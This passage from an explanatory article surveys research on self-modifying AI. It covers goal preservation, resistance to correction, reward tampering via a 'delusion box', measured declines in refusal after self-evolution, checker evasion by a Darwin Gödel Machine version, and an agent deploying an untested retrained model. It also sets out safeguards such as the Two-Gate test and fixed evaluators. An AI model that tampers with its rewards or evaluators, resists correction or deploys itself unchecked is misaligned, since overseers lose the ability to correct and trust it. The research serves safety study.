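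Another weakness of the explanation in terms of set-up is that it assumes people write the software that gives a model its tools and routes. A self-programming system may have written part of that software itself, as the forecasting agent did when it added forty computers to its scaffold. People can still control what the system isn't allowed to change, such as the network and the permissions of its account. Irregular also wants the owners to decide whether an agent may change the model at all, and to evaluate and approve the result before anybody uses it.

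Fan and colleagues, who had asked their model to edit its own weights, similarly call for a person to approve every model made by a model, according to The Rio Times. In their experiment, the model had no internet access, and each session ended with a version that somebody could test before using it. Irregular's agent could train a new model and put it into service without giving anyone a chance to test it, and the next agent to start would run on it.

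## Whether the original purpose survives repeated changes

The fiftieth version of a self-programming system may no longer serve the purpose of the first, even when a person approves every version. Each change can look harmless compared with the previous version, but the differences add up. Experiments suggest that current systems do not prevent this by themselves, although one line of theory suggests that capable systems will, because they will protect their goals.

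### Why a system might protect its goal

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known form of the theory. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which he presented at a conference in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification unless their designers counteract this tendency.

A later essay, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot whose utility function someone tries to extend to checkers. Suppose the robot's present function counts only chess wins, and the robot is considering two changes to its code. One doubles the speed of its move search, so every later version will win more games. The other adds points for checkers, so later versions will divide their time and win half as many games of chess. Those later versions would be content with the result,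 but the present version makes the decision, and by its function the second change loses half of all future wins. It therefore makes the first change and rejects the second.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his presentation, also allows three exceptions:

- A utility function may refer to itself. If it rewards time during which the stored function has the value zero, the best plan is to overwrite it.
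- Storing a large function takes up resources, so the system may delete parts that it never expects to use.
- In a conflict, a system may gain by adding a costly desire for revenge to its function and letting its opponent see this, because the threat may prevent an attack. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

He considers the first two unlikely in practice. The third is harder to dismiss, since any system with rivals might face it. In all three, the system uses its present function to decide, and replacing that function scores higher than keeping it. The argument therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that such a system will keep its goals.

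### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, an agent does two things at each step. It acts on the world, and it chooses the utility function or the policy (the rule for picking actions) that it will have at the next step. Whether it keeps its goal depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas:

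$$\text{hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{ignorant: } \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{realistic: } \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step *k*, $u_t$ is the present utility function, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two always use the present one. The subscript "same" means the agent predicts the future as if its present policy would keep choosing the actions, and "new" means it takes into account that a changed policy will act differently.

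In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets the agent replace its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose a win is worth 1, the agent wins half its games, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the weights add up to 10. After the replacement, every move would have equal utility, and the agent would win perhaps one game in twenty.

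| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps it |

The theorems generalise this. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a function that gives every outcome the maximum score is always an optimal plan. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may ruin itself by accident.

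Everitt and colleagues prove that every later policy of the realistic agent will act as well as the first, judged by the first utility function. If the current policy is the best one by that function, a successor that would do worse in some situation that might arise has a lower expected value, so the agent doesn't choose it. The same argument applies to each successor it does choose. The agent can still adopt changes that make it faster without making its decisions worse. Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict gain. The newer theorem holds however the agent breaks ties. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is also realistic in this sense, since its target theorem measures both futures by the present function.

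Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent still has problems. If its designers made a mistake in the first utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its goals over time, it may modify itself so that it stops learning them. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. This last problem is awkward for builders who mainly want to find out what a system can do, since the agent that best preserves its goal may remove the behaviour they built it for.

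### Changing the inputs instead of the goal

A realistic agent keeps its utility function but may still tamper with the function's input. For example, the chess agent could alter the program that reports results, and its function would then count wins that never happened.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent replace its own observations with anything it likes. They compared four agents:

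- One that collects a reward signal uses the box to set the signal to its maximum.
- One that has to bring about certain observations uses the box to produce them.
- One that earns utility by predicting its next observation feeds itself a predictable sequence.
- One that tries to rule out as many explanations of its world as possible avoids constant use of the box, because observations it has written itself teach it nothing about the world outside.

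The agent that collects rewards doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects without using it. Trying to use the box is worth more than *P*, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not trying is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore try at the latest when

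$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

which is two-thirds if the average reward is 0.5. Ring and Orseau note that the proofs of a Gödel machine would not prevent this.

Omohundro's remedy is to define utility by what happens in the world instead of by a number in the machine's memory. That is the right aim, but an agent knows the world only through its observations, so somebody has to specify how it should infer the state of the world from them.

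The agent that rules out explanations pursues a formal version of the aim of finding out, and the box can't satisfy that aim. But the agent's utility function doesn't account for harm, and it may not lead to useful knowledge. In Ring and Orseau's model, each coin toss rules out about half of the remaining explanations, so this agent, like one rewarded only for surprise, could watch coin tosses forever.

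In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring found that an agent able to rewrite itself can lose the ability to pursue its goal, which makes it mortal in a sense. They also considered an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. There, once a reward-collecting agent can set its own reward to the maximum, it only has to keep it there, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. They argue this for a simple case with one alternative program, which never gets any reward. Most of their results are arguments rather than full proofs.

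### What the theorems leave out

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent has an explicit utility function and knows how each modification will affect its later behaviour. They call relaxing the second assumption an important next step.

Agents built on foundation models satisfy neither assumption. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no identifiable utility function. Its purpose is spread over the model's weights, the prompts, the scaffold and the benchmark, none of which assigns a value to every possible future. It also predicts the effects of its own changes poorly, since about half of its attempts to improve itself produced a version that could no longer edit code.

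So the theorems don't guarantee that such an agent will preserve its purpose, and for the same reason they don't show that it will resist correction. A more capable model without a stored function might still follow Omohundro's reasoning if it can foresee that a change would defeat its present aims.

Current systems use an acceptance test to decide whether to keep a new version, and changes in anything the test doesn't measure don't affect the result. A version that has stopped refusing harmful requests can get the same score on a coding benchmark as one that still refuses them. If caution sometimes lowers the score, the version without it will even score higher.

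### Measured losses of safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, looking separately at changes to weights, memory, workflow and tools. Some of these agents change only their notes or their weights, so they are not self-programming systems in the narrow sense.

The clearest comparisons involve memory and workflow. In the memory test, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. In the workflow test, 20 rounds of automated search improved the steps an agent follows to solve small programming exercises. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents for harmful software, with and without these changes. The last column gives the results after a simple one-sentence remedy. The first agent was told to treat its notes as "references" and not as rules,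 and the second to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The fall in the memory test is large, and the foundation model didn't change. But the baseline agent had no notes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the advice in the notes from the effect of a longer input.

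The improved workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers independently and combined them, preferring detailed solutions. A refusal contains no solution, so the workflow tends to pass over it for any answer that does. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each attempt, independently of the others, it refuses all three times in only 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how a system can become much less safe even though the model's own tendency to refuse stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine had added a similar step to itself.

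Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on coding tasks they generated themselves, and all of them were less safe afterwards. Two models followed over 200 training steps declined steadily, and safety fell even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. For one model, brief safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Another agent, which had learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided. The control was the same model before training, which establishes the decline but not whether it matters that the system directed its own training. Testing that would require a model trained equally long on tasks chosen by people. Irregular's 2026 demonstration,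 in which retraining removed a refusal, leaves the same question open.

Memory could also change an agent suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It was stable up to round 50, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. In a related test with 40 cases, the researchers wrote the agents' past experiences themselves. Leading models chose what had earned good ratings over what the user needed in more than 60% of cases. In one, an agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the memories, no model did this. The test shows that a misleading history can mislead a good model, but it didn't measure how often real histories are misleading.

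The results for tools show that agents are careless with them, but not that agents become more careless over time, because none of the figures compares an agent with its earlier self. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first made a tool for a harmless job and then could reuse it for a task where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Agents also accepted software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code at least 92% of the time. When Shao and colleagues told two of the models to look for danger and refuse unsafe projects, both refused nearly 70%.

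### When improvement undermines learning

People can correct a system that has drifted from its original purpose only if it can still learn from corrections. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show how a self-modifying system can lose this ability even though every change looks like an improvement. They call this conflict between improving and staying able to learn the utility–learning tension.

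Suppose a program has to learn which points on a line are red and which are blue. It fits a polynomial to the examples and classifies a point as red where the polynomial is above zero. With ten examples and a degree of nine, some polynomial will always fit perfectly, even if the colours were chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the program will get the eleventh point right. If the program's utility depends on its fit to the examples, and it can raise its own degree whenever this improves the fit, each change will raise its utility. It will eventually be able to fit any set of colours without having learned to predict the colours of new points.

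The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For the curves above it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner is still guaranteed to learn from a finite number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the VC dimension of everything it could turn itself into stays below a fixed limit. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because the system chooses among all of them.

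They propose an acceptance test with two conditions, which they call Two-Gate. The new version must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most *K*. It must also lower the error on *n* separate examples by at least

$$2\varepsilon + \tau, \qquad \varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where δ is the accepted risk that the measurements mislead. Each measured error may be wrong by ε, so a difference of 2ε could be an illusion, and what remains, τ, is a real gain. The number of accepted changes is then limited. If the error starts at 30%, the best possible error is 10% and τ is 2 points, the system can make at most ten.

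The formula requires a very large number of examples for a self-programming agent. If the foundation model is fixed and the agent's code has at most *L* bits, the VC dimension is at most *L*, because a set of programs can't produce more labellings than it has members. A scaffold of 100,000 characters has about 800,000 bits. If the formula's unspecified constant is set to 1, bringing ε down to 10 points would take about 80 million examples, while coding benchmarks have a few hundred. This is a worst case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks often learn far better than such bounds predict. They also assume that all examples come from one unchanging source, while an agent's own changes may affect what it encounters. The result is most useful as a warning against letting a system grow without limit on the same small set of tests.

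*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to safety. Human feedback, written principles and runtime restrictions are all signals that the system has to learn from or that people use to control it. These signals stop working if optimisation makes the system resist further updates. A system could pass every current safety test even though it has lost the ability to respond to later corrections.

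### Keeping one part fixed

A natural precaution is to prevent the system from changing one part of itself, so that this part can evaluate or halt the rest. Lenat did something like this when he protected part of EURISKO's code, and Two-Gate also depends on it. Wang and colleagues point out that a system under pressure to raise its utility has an incentive to weaken the gate. They see three ways to protect it: make it immutable, enforce it from outside, or let the system change it only in ways that preserve the limit on flexibility. The third option requires another safeguard to protect the first, which leads to a regress they don't claim to solve. For systems that rely on proofs, this option also runs into the Löbian obstacle.

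A fixed evaluator holds every version to the same standard. Suppose the evaluator had reserved 200 harmful requests and accepted only versions that refused at least 95% of them. At the rates in the memory test, the agent without notes would have passed and the later one would have failed. Keeping the original standard matters because a rule that lets each version's refusal rate fall 2 percentage points below its parent's could permit a 40-point drop over 20 changes. A fixed part that can halt the system also helps with faults that no test anticipated, as long as somebody or something notices them in time.

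This protects the evaluator's code, but its judgements may still be wrong. Version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine got past its checker without changing it, and the delusion box has the same effect in theory. Even if the system can't alter the evidence, the evaluator can detect only what its tests cover. For example, an agent that still refuses all 200 reserved requests may have become careless about refunds.

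Omohundro doubted that barriers would hold. He argued that an intelligent system will treat any barrier to a change that serves its goals as a problem to solve, for instance by building a second agent to do what it may not do itself. He called preventing self-improvement with barriers "a hopeless task". His argument is about systems that plan far ahead in pursuit of one goal, and it is weaker when a barrier leaves the system free to improve in most respects. But it shows that the fixed part should judge the behavior of the whole system, including any programs it starts, and not only the original agent's files.

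How much ability is lost depends on what stays fixed. Two-Gate will reject real improvements that need more flexibility than the limit allows, or whose gain is too small to measure. A fixed evaluator may also become outdated, because tests that challenged the first version can be too easy for the fiftieth. But hyperagents that could rewrite their rule for choosing parents did no better than those with a rule written by people, so keeping that rule fixed seems to have done little harm.

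Mistakes in the fixed part also persist. If some of the 200 requests are harmless, every later version will still have to refuse them. People therefore need a method of changing the evaluator that is unavailable to the system. This is harder when the owners rely on the system to write their software, because it may then be drafting the next version of its own evaluator.
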